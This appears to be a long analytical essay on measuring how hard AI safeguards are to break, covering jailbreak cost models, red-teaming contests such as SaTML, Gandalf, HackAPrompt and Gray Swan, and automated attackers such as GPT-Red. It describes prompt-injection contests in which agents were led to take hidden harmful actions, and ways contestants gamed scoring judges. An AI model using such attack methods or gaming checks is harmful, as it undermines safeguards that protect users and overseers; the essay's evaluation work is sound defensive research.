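In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt an attack. Of these, 60 will spend up to 200 hours on it, 30 up to 500 hours and 10 up to 1,000. The attack takes 800 hours without AI and 400 hours with an unguarded assistant, including the time spent making 100 requests. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing harm, and anyone who gives up has none.

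| Situation | Hours needed | People who finish | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 800 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 400 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Each request takes 1.5 hours to jailbreak | 550 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Attacker finds a universal jailbreak in 50 hours | 450 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Attacker copies a universal jailbreak in 1 hour | 401 | 40 | 0.4 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.3 attacks per year. Safeguards that delay the attacker by 150 hours remove all the added risk, while safeguards that delay the attacker by 50 hours remove none. The results depend heavily on the attackers' patience. If the middle group were willing to spend 440 hours instead of 500, a 50-hour delay would stop them.

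In this example, the Institute's 40-fold improvement would add seven hours of work and deter nobody. Even if a novice needed ten times as long as the Institute's expert, the project would take 470 hours and the same 40 people would finish. Patience varies more smoothly in reality, so any delay would probably deter a few people. But a large relative increase in jailbreaking time can still reduce risk only slightly if the rest of the project takes months.

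Red-teaming can't show how long real attackers would persist, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make each one conservative. One such assumption is that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real attacker who met a refusal might look up the answer elsewhere and lose only a few minutes.

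### How long the price has to stay high

A safeguard can be useful even if it only works for a time. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of developing a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can still delay misuse. The Institute uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious people can use it.

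The value of this time depends on what defenders do with it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and helping the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-driven attacks. She also warns that there may be too little time for such projects, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

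Open-weight models limit the buffer, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's classifiers or bans. In July 2026 the Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, a safeguard against cyber misuse will lose most of its usefulness within a year. That favours measuring cost, since a defence that an unlimited attacker could break may still hold for as long as it is needed.

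### After the first break

This reply works only if jailbreaking continues to take a lot of effort. In the example, the first attacker spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak, but anyone who gets a copy needs only one hour. Someone who assumes an unlimited attacker can argue that the 50 hours hardly matter, because one determined person will eventually do that work for everyone else.

Clymer and colleagues answer that the developer can act too. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to complete their projects. They assume the developer will fix the problem or restrict access within one month.

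Closing a jailbreak quickly could stop some attackers before they finish. Suppose an attacker needs 400 hours and starts on the day the jailbreak appears. At 40 hours a week, the work takes ten weeks, so if the developer closes the jailbreak after four, the attacker has done only 160 hours. But an attacker who had already done 300 hours when the jailbreak appeared would have time to finish.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The approach also doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

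Attack methods also improve. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the UK AI Security Institute's team has developed more sophisticated attacks. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique the Institute announced in February 2026. Timm and colleagues deliberately left such adaptive methods out of their cost estimates, so their lower limit of $14,000 for the strongest models applies only to static attacks. By the standards of *The Attacker Moves Second*, that figure is weak evidence of how strong those models are.

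The safety case therefore requires testing to continue as long as the model is in use. Red-teamers search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might. The developer also buys jailbreaks when their price falls enough that a novice could afford them. A falling price would be a warning that the hours measured before release no longer apply.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If either model can do what the attacker needs, the high cost of jailbreaking a competitor's model provides little protection.

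This creates an odd incentive in the safety case, which counts only the risk that a new assistant adds. Suppose an equally capable rival is already on the market and takes an hour to jailbreak. The baseline in the example would then be 0.4 attacks per year instead of 0.1. The new assistant would add no risk even without safeguards, so a competitor's carelessness could let its developer meet the threshold.

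### Defences built to pass the test

A published budget also gives developers a target. If customers require a model to withstand 100 queries, its developer has little reason to make it withstand more. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target, and some of the 12 defences illustrate the risk. The developers of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, for example, trained them on attacks they had generated themselves, and both defences failed against new ones.

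Timm and colleagues take the opposite approach and publish a minimum standard for developers, covering 67 jailbreak techniques that combine into more than 100 million attacks. They agree that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but argue that failing it shows the developer has neglected defences already in use elsewhere. This seems right for the weakest models. If a universal jailbreak costs $58, even a defence built narrowly for the test would block attacks that people can easily find. The standard is much less informative about models that already pass.

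Improvements can also be narrow even when no one is trying to game a test. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that expert-guided attacks found for biology fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four subject areas stayed about the same or rose.

Fixing the attacks in a test is more likely to make its results misleading than fixing the number of queries. A developer who bans accounts after 100 suspicious messages will do well on a 100-query test, and the ban will also hinder real attackers if new accounts are hard to get. But training a classifier on the test's own prompts may improve the score without making the model any harder to jailbreak outside the test.

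Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding the developer to train on the red team's queries, except to patch the jailbreaks it finds. This exception is large because successful attacks are the most useful ones to train on. Real attackers would face the same patches, but the red team's later results could still overstate how well the defence protects against methods the red team never tried. A second red team whose attacks the developer has never seen would help reveal any overstatement. Testers should also continue past the official budget, because a defence built to survive 100 queries may fail soon afterwards.

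## Whose effort counts: the average attacker, the best one or the crowd

A limit of 100 queries per person means little unless we know who is attacking. A practised red-teamer may need only ten, a beginner may use all 100 without success, and a thousand beginners have 100,000 between them. Competitions and games show how much this matters, because many people attack the same targets under the same rules.

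One of the best documented is a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on the security of machine learning. As Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, teams protected a six-character secret in a model's instructions with a prompt and optional filters, then tried to extract each other's secrets. The best three attacks and defences won cash and a travel grant. The organisers accepted 44 defences, and 65 teams attacked them in 137,063 conversations. The success rate depends on what we count:

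| Unit | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,461 of 137,063 | 4% |
| Pairs of attacking team and defence | 610 of 1,186 | 51% |
| Attacking teams that broke at least one defence | 35 of 65 | 54% |
| Defences that at least one team broke | 44 of 44 | 100% |

The 100% figure is less informative than it looks because an average of 27 teams tried each defence. If each team had an independent 10% chance of breaking a defence, it would survive all 27 only 6% of the time.

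The 4% success rate is misleading in a different way, because teams often extracted a secret from the same defence many times. The rate works out to about 25 conversations per success. If each team's repeated successes against the same defence count as one, the figure rises to about 225.

### Most people stop early and a few keep going

Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, has attracted more than a million players since May 2023. It is a standard password game whose only reward is reaching the next level. Players averaged roughly 40 prompts and guesses and 13 minutes of play, based on figures in *Gandalf the Red*, by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025).

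A randomised trial in autumn 2024 assigned each of 15,448 players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks. Players sent an average of 18 prompts each. On average they solved between one and two of the six levels, depending on the model and the task, and the first level has no defence. Of those who played the last level, which combines several defences, between 2.9% and 6.4% got the password. Only people who had solved all the earlier levels could play it, so the success rate among all players would presumably be much lower.

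Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed. It counts a very persistent player only once, unlike a success rate per query. But a session ends when the player finds the password or stops playing, so someone who leaves after two prompts counts the same as someone who fails after 200, and a level that bored players into quitting would look secure.

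In the game presented in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), each player writes a prompt to protect an access code and attacks other players' defences, which the attackers can't see, for points on a public leaderboard. A success rate from this game therefore depends partly on how well the players defend, so it is a poor measure of the model alone.

The clearest evidence on how successes are spread among people comes from a competition on Gray Swan's Arena. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most scenarios, participants had to make an AI agent take a harmful action without revealing the action in its reply to the user. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

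The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes.

| | Attempts per person | Successes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | About 4,800 | About 150 |
| Other 414 | About 80 | About 2.5 |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but persistence would explain the figures equally well. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, like everyone else, and had more successes because they made 60 times as many attempts. They may still have been more skilled, since good attackers may choose harder targets. But with a cap of 100 attempts per person, their results might have looked ordinary.

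Activity on Crucible was similarly uneven.

### Attempts per success

HackAPrompt, a competition in 2023, drew over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries. In ten increasingly difficult challenges, they had to make one of three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could test prompts on a practice page before submitting their best ones for a share of $37,500 in prizes. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues collected more than 600,000 prompts (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). The practice prompts are anonymous, so we can't tell from them how many people succeeded.

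Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition was larger still. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in a month. They tried to make agents running on 22 models break their own rules in 44 scenarios, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Prizes totaled $171,800.

| Contest or game | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
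|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | 560,161 | 43,295 | 13 |
| HackAPrompt, submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 1.2 |
| Gandalf, randomised trial | 279,675 | About 16,000–30,000 levels | 9–18 |
| SaTML 2024 | 137,063 | 5,461 | 25 |
| Gray Swan, agents | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 29 |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 |

The two HackAPrompt figures differ so much because people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked when they practised. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7%, dividing by user sessions; dividing by attempts gives 3.4%.

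The last three figures in the table are surprisingly close, given how different the tasks and models were. This may be a coincidence, but people in an open contest also tend to abandon targets they can't break and repeat attacks that work, which brings the averages for hard and easy targets closer together. The figures therefore don't show that a person generally needs about 30 attempts to break a model.

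Results for individual models vary much more. In the injection competition, 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which makes Opus 17 times as robust by this measure. But participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13, which is less than a threefold difference.

The two comparisons differ partly because the successes against Opus were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 35%.

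### The arithmetic of crowds

Suppose 500 people attack a model, each with an independent 2% chance of success within their budget. The chance that all fail is 0.98^500, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.9%. With 35 people, that chance is already slightly better than even. To keep the chance that any of the 500 succeeds below 5%, a developer would have to cut each person's chance from 2% to about 0.01%.

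The last level of Gandalf is a real target of about this difficulty. In one version, 2.9% of players beat it, so a group of 100 similar players would have a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds.

If people work independently but differ in skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least as high as if everyone had the average chance. For example, if two people each have a 50% chance, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. An expert who always succeeds and a beginner who never does also average 50%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 100%.

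When skill is uneven, the result depends on whether the experts take part, and their decisions are often linked. A low prize or a rival contest in the same week could keep most of them away. Attempts are also linked when people share methods. If 500 people copy the same published jailbreak, they effectively have one try between them, because the method either works on the new model or it doesn't.

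| 500 attackers | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 2% chance | Over 99.9% |
| 10 experts who always succeed, 490 beginners who never do | 100% |
| The same group, but beginners replace the experts | 0% |
| 20 methods shared among them, each with a 2% chance of working | 33% |
| One method shared by all, with a 2% chance of working | 2% |

In every row except the third, the average attacker has a 2% chance of success and the expected number of successes is ten. But in the last row, the crowd has a 98% chance of no successes and a 2% chance of 500. The average success rate therefore doesn't determine how likely a crowd is to succeed.

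Giving people more time is also different from adding more people. The 490 beginners in the second row, for example, would fail no matter how long they tried.

### One method, many successes

In real contests, people often share and reuse attacks. The 5,461 successful conversations at SaTML had only 408 different openings, judged by their first 20 characters. In the injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues searched a selection of 2,679 successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording. One person produced all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each produced all the attacks in another group.

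A count of successful attacks can greatly overstate how many weaknesses a crowd has found. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain many repeats of the same one.

How well an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it first beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the few people who can beat the strongest model may also have attacks that work on most of the others, and a simple count of successes greatly understates how much the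 best attacker matters.

A copied attack may fail even on the model it originally beat, as many did when the researchers repeated them. An attack that works half the time needs three independent tries for an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Attacks also go out of date. Schulhoff and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT during HackAPrompt often failed on a newer version, probably because OpenAI had made it more resistant.

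Someone who reuses a crowd's best attacks can still succeed with very few queries. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the agent competition and tried them on 19 models. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The original participants had averaged 29 attempts per success. The selection favours the attacker because many of the attacks had already beaten the same models, but the attacks also worked well on two models that weren't in the competition.

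The attacks in Tensor Trust transferred in a similar way. Players wrote them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Toyer and colleagues found that many also worked on other models. Some of the strategies also made it easier to attack real applications very different from the game.

### How prizes change the count

HackAPrompt's organisers wanted short attacks, so they scored each successful prompt as

difficulty × (100,000 − number of tokens),

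and doubled the score if the target was ChatGPT. Cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 50 raised its score by less than 0.5%. But once a team had beaten ChatGPT on every challenge it could solve, shortening its prompts was the only way left to improve.

Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, and nobody solved the tenth. They kept sending prompts until the deadline, and the prompts became shorter as it approached. Some teams partly automated the shortening. Many of the 600,000 prompts were therefore probably attempts to refine a working attack rather than find one.

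Prizes also affected which models people attacked. GPT-3 received only 10% of the practice prompts, although the organisers had expected it to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. ChatGPT, which had a double score, received 49%, and FlanT5-XXL, which had a separate $2,000 prize, received 41%. The success rate was 7% or 8% on all three, even though the organisers had found ChatGPT harder to attack in their own tests. People who had beaten ChatGPT had a good reason to keep sending variations of a working prompt, which would raise the success rate on that model.

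At SaTML, the organisers deducted points for queries. A team that extracted a secret earned 1,050 points minus 50 for each scored conversation, so its score reached zero at 21 conversations. But teams could first practise on the same defence without penalty, with a different secret. Before bonuses and other adjustments, a team with 100 practice conversations and one scored conversation earned 1,000 points, while a team that skipped practice and needed five scored conversations earned 800. The rule rewarded preparation, and counting only scored conversations would make the team that practised look like the more efficient attacker.

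Teams were charged per conversation, so they also had a reason to send more messages in each one. About 15% of successful conversations contained at least four messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones, though longer conversations may simply work better. Another rule cut a defence's value by 15% each time a team broke it. After ten breaks it was worth a fifth of its original value, which encouraged good teams to use their queries on defences that few others could break.

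Attempts in the injection competition were free, and participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate was 12.8% per submission but 3.2% per attempt.

Gray Swan's agent competition had separate prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first to break a target. Zou and colleagues don't separate the effects of these prizes, but the effects could be large. Suppose an attacker needs 60 careful queries to find a method that works.

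| Prize for | What she does | Queries per rewarded success |
|---|---|---|
| First break | Stops after 60 queries | 60 |
| Number of breaks | Uses the method on 20 more scenarios, at two queries each | 5 |
| Speed | Sends 150 hasty queries in half the time | 150 |
| Shortest prompt | Spends 60 more queries on shortening the prompt | 120 |

Her skill and the model are the same in each case, but the number of queries per success varies by a factor of about 30. Organisers could reduce this problem by reporting how many queries each person made before their first success in each scenario, which leaves out later repetition and polishing. This change wouldn't remove the effect of a prize for speed.

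Prizes also encourage people to exploit the automated judge. In one of Zou and colleagues' scenarios, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its rules prohibited. One participant passed by getting the agent to repeat "week-end" 100 times, which is weak evidence that it would hold a conversation in French.

### Who turns up

Results from different years are comparable only if similar people take part. In the Arena's first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but that clever red-teamers could usually break them within about a day. These are the times of the fastest participants, and most of the others may have needed far longer or never succeeded.

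Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacks on agents take more technical knowledge than attacks on chatbots. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan didn't work hard to keep people involved. The version the company launched in October 2026 includes beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work. Its opening contest offered more than seven times the prize money of the earlier injection competition.

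Changes in who takes part could affect results even if the models stayed the same. Suppose a contest has ten experts, each with an independent 20% chance of breaking a model, and nobody else has any chance. At least one expert succeeds 89% of the time. If five of them leave, the figure falls to 67%, and the unchanged model looks safer. Adding beginners would also lower the success rate per person without making an expert attack any less likely.

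Skilled people are scarce, which is one reason to automate red-teaming. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it trained an automated attacker because its existing red-teaming methods didn't scale.

### Choosing a summary

The median person's effort is the right summary for questions about ordinary users, such as whether a safeguard deters casual misuse or how soon to block an account. Pfister and colleagues estimate that ending a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all of Gandalf's defences, so most of those players must have triggered a defence several times before they succeeded. On a hard target, though, the median person fails, so the share of people who succeed within a stated budget is more useful.

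For a criminal group that can hire skilled people, the top 1% is a better guide. But 1% of the injection competition is five people, and 1% of the teams at SaTML is less than one team. Picking the winners afterwards also overstates their ability, because some of them were lucky. In a contest with several waves, the organisers can avoid this bias by choosing the top performers from the first wave and measuring their success in the second.

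Whether any participant succeeded matters most when one success can do harm on its own or when others can copy it, as with a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. But at least one success becomes more likely as more people try, so a model that 50 people failed to break may be weaker than one that a single person out of 5,000 broke.

Testers can correct for the number of participants by calculating how often a smaller group, drawn at random from them, would have included at least one success. They can use the ASR@k estimator for this, with people in place of queries, because the order of the participants doesn't matter if they work separately. In Anthropic's public demo, 4 of the 339 participants that the company counted got answers to all eight questions. A random group of 50 would have included at least one of them 47% of the time, so a company that invited only 50 such people could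 easily have reported that nobody succeeded.

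## Whether automated attacks can stand in for people

A contest with hundreds of human attackers takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, so most published query counts come from automated attackers. These counts are useful for judging human attackers only if the success of automated attacks correlates with that of human ones.

An automated attack could stand in for people if it succeeds on as many requests or scenarios as they do, finds the same weaknesses, or ranks models in the same order. A customer choosing between two models needs only the ranking to be right. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them needs the attack to find the same ones people would. A safety case that estimates how long a novice would need depends on the attack succeeding as often as people do.

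An automated attack can rank models in the same order as people do without matching their success rates or succeeding in the same scenarios. Suppose people jailbreak model A in 60% of scenarios and model B in 30%, while a program succeeds in 20% and 10%. The program ranks the models correctly, but its success rates are a third of those people achieve. The scenarios where it succeeds on model A could also all be ones where people failed.

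Few researchers have tested people and programs on the same targets, and the results have changed a great deal since 2024.

### Conversations against single messages, 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI, 2024) tested four defences applied to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Experienced red-teamers attacked through an ordinary chat window and had at most 30 minutes each per request. Up to three people tried the same request, each starting from scratch. Reviewers and then a language model checked the apparent successes.

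People succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences whose reported success rates for automated attacks were in single digits. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three defences they could download, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried.

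The programs were at a large disadvantage because they could send only one message per conversation, whereas people could keep talking. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. If the other 8% were spread evenly over the defences, a human success rate of 70% would include only about 6 percentage points from single-message jailbreaks, close to the programs' own rate. People limited to one message would have put more work into it, so 6% probably underestimates how often they would have succeeded. Still, much of the gap between people and programs may have come from being able to hold a conversation rather than from human ingenuity. An automated attack that held conversations already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't available.

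People and programs also spent very different amounts of effort. In a second experiment, the target was a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology. The red-teamers found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and stopped the experiment after 240 hours of work. People recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than the six programs combined. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, but the 240 hours come to at least 5.6 hours for each question answered. The programs ran with their default settings.

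Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of success rates. Their study is good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on single-message tests, but a poor guide to how people compare with current programs, many of which hold conversations and revise their attacks after each refusal.

### A crowd against one search, 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* offers a closer comparison, along with an evaluation of 12 defences. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to hijack AI agents in AgentDojo's simulated office and travel tasks. In 29 scenarios, people and the paper's automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence.

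| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | Less than 69% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can't yet rely entirely on automated methods. The 100% success rate for people supports this, but it combines the successes of a crowd. The automated search broke 20 scenarios and the best individual apparently broke 22, so a lucky run of the search could have matched that person. The search also did better than two people who persisted through every scenario.

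Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, which counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The search ran only once per scenario, although Nasr and colleagues think its results would vary a lot between runs. With one run each, we can't tell whether its nine failures were bad luck or whether those scenarios were beyond its abilities. If they were bad luck, and every run had a 69% chance of success, five independent runs per scenario would have had a 92% chance of breaking all 29. If the nine scenarios were beyond its abilities, more runs would not have helped.

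Nasr and colleagues also describe the crowd as more efficient, with the best participant using as few as 50 queries. That figure seems to leave out everyone else's queries. If 300 people had each sent 50 queries for a scenario, the crowd would have used 15,000, compared with at most 800 for the search.

Other differences favoured the program. It applied the same effort to every scenario, while people chose where to spend their time, so the best participant's 75% may include failures on scenarios they barely tried. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, whereas the program, when attacking a filter, received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

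### When a defence seems to help the attacker

The same contest shows how misleading human success rates per submission can be. For five of the defences, the organisers ran one task both with and without the defence, on six model configurations each. People's success rate per submission was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 combinations, lower in 10 and unchanged in three. Some of the largest changes were:

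| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

Attacks worked two and a half times as often on the version with a filter such as Protect AI or PromptGuard. This is more likely because different people, or the same people at different stages, attacked the two versions than because the filter made attacks easier. Someone who had found a working attack on the undefended version may have reused it on the defended one. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which gave people with a working attack good reason to submit many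 shortened copies of it. Fifty such copies from one person can noticeably raise the whole group's success rate.

The rates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that people broke every scenario. The success rate with the defence is 0.0% in three of the 30 combinations, including both GPT-5 configurations with Protect AI. Either these combinations weren't among the 29 scenarios, or successes were so rare that the rate rounds to zero.

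The search shows a defence's effect more clearly because it followed the same procedure each time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it broke every scenario when there was no defence, 94% with PromptGuard and 89% with MELON. A program can therefore measure a defence's effect better than people can, even when people are the stronger attackers. A contest could give equally clear results if the organisers randomly assigned people to the two versions and counted each person's first success.

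### GPT-Red against the contest entrants, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reported a much larger gap, this time in the program's favour. It had used self-play to train a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, with an attacker and a varied group of defenders training at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

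OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in a copy of Gray Swan's 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

OpenAI's announcement presents the 13% as a share of scenarios, but in the competition's own data, participants together broke far more than that. Dziemian and colleagues saved at most nine successful attacks per scenario for each model, and they saved 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 scenarios. That is more than a third of the scenarios available, since the main part of the competition had 37 and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second half. The 13% can't be the competition's success rate per attempt either, because no model's rate exceeded 8.5%.

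In the technical paper, OpenAI calls the measure an average attack success rate. This may mean the share of submitted attacks that worked, which was 12.8% across all the models in the competition, or the share of saved human attacks that worked when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.1. In the second case, most of the attacks would have been aimed at other targets, since only 109 of the 2,679 saved attacks came from successes against GPT-5.1.

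On either reading, 13% is the success rate of a typical attack by a person, while 84% is the success rate of an attack that GPT-Red selected after practising on the target. The difference matters because a crowd makes many attacks. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 14 of them would have an 86% chance of at least one success. Attacks on the same scenario tend to fail together, so a crowd would need more than 14 to reach 86%, but it would also make more than 14. OpenAI's result shows that GPT-Red is far better than the average entry, but not whether it would beat the competition's best participants.

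### What each side spent

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours for either side, and nobody has published the hours that people spent on the competition. Of the 13 models in it, GPT-5.1 joined late and so received the fewest attempts. People may have seemed weak against it partly because they had less time.

The paper plots GPT-Red's success against the number of times it used a tool for testing attacks on the target. That count can be lower than the number of queries. In one of OpenAI's examples from a different test, GPT-Red wrote a short program that tried five variations of an attack five times each, sending 25 queries in a single step.

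OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5, which is preparation no participant could have had. GPT-5.1 may well have been among those models, so perhaps only the scenarios were new to GPT-Red. Participants saw the models under random pseudonyms. An estimate of the resources an attack takes should include this training, but a developer who already has GPT-Red can reasonably leave it out, because testing the next model requires no new attacker.

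The paper also reports a less publicised but more balanced comparison, in which OpenAI gave the same task to GPT-5.5, a general model without special training as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack for each scenario without testing it on the target, it did about as well as people did on average. It did considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore seems to come from practice on the target.

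Automated attackers, like people, improve with practice because they learn from earlier replies. In another experiment, OpenAI gave an automated attacker a fixed number of queries, either as independent attempts or in sequence so that it could learn from each reply. It succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Programs that learn this way are a better model of human attackers than earlier ones, most of which scrambled a request at random. ASR@k for such a program must therefore be calculated from its attempts in the order they happened, as it is for people.

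### Does automation break as much?

For prompt injection, automated attacks can now probably stand in for a typical human attacker. In 2025, one run of an automated search already did about as well as a persistent individual, and GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than a general model that matches the average human entry. It is still unknown whether any program breaks as many scenarios as a whole crowd. The 29-scenario test is the only direct comparison, and the crowd won it with hundreds of times as many people as the search had runs.

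The evidence on jailbreaks is older and more mixed. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people only on prompt injection, and says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-message attacks. In Anthropic's public demo, people found a universal jailbreak after the company's synthetic attacks failed to produce one. But the UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking now produces universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. Crucible's higher solve rate for automated attacks doesn't settle whether they can stand in for people, because the people who automated their attacks differed in other ways from those who worked by hand.

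Many results reported as automated also involve a good deal of human work. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence and wrote separate scoring rules for several of them. They point out that the best approach to attacking image classifiers was also usually for a person to write code that then found the attack. A developer who runs the same program on a new defence without that preparation may get a much lower success rate, but this would not show that skilled people would fail.

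### Does it find the same weaknesses?

People and automated attacks can have equal success rates without exposing the same weaknesses. If each breaks half of the scenarios, they may have broken the same half or opposite halves. In the second case, a developer who fixed every scenario the program broke would not have fixed any that people broke.

In the 29-scenario comparison, people broke every scenario, including nine that the search did not break. Nasr and colleagues also looked over the search's attacks, informally and without a systematic count, and noticed no completely new strategy, so the program seemed to be reusing ideas that people had already published.

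OpenAI used to see a lack of variety as the main limitation of automated attackers. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which it wrote around the time of its o1 models, explained that such attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's view had changed by the time it wrote *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, which describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that can find new and realistic attacks from start to finish.

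But attackers may already know an attack that is new to the developer. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from the 2025 competition into 27 strategies, the same class had the highest success rate, though only by a small margin (4.3% against 4.1% for the next). Participants had used it thousands of times. If GPT-Red found it independently, this is good evidence that a program and a crowd can find the same weakness.

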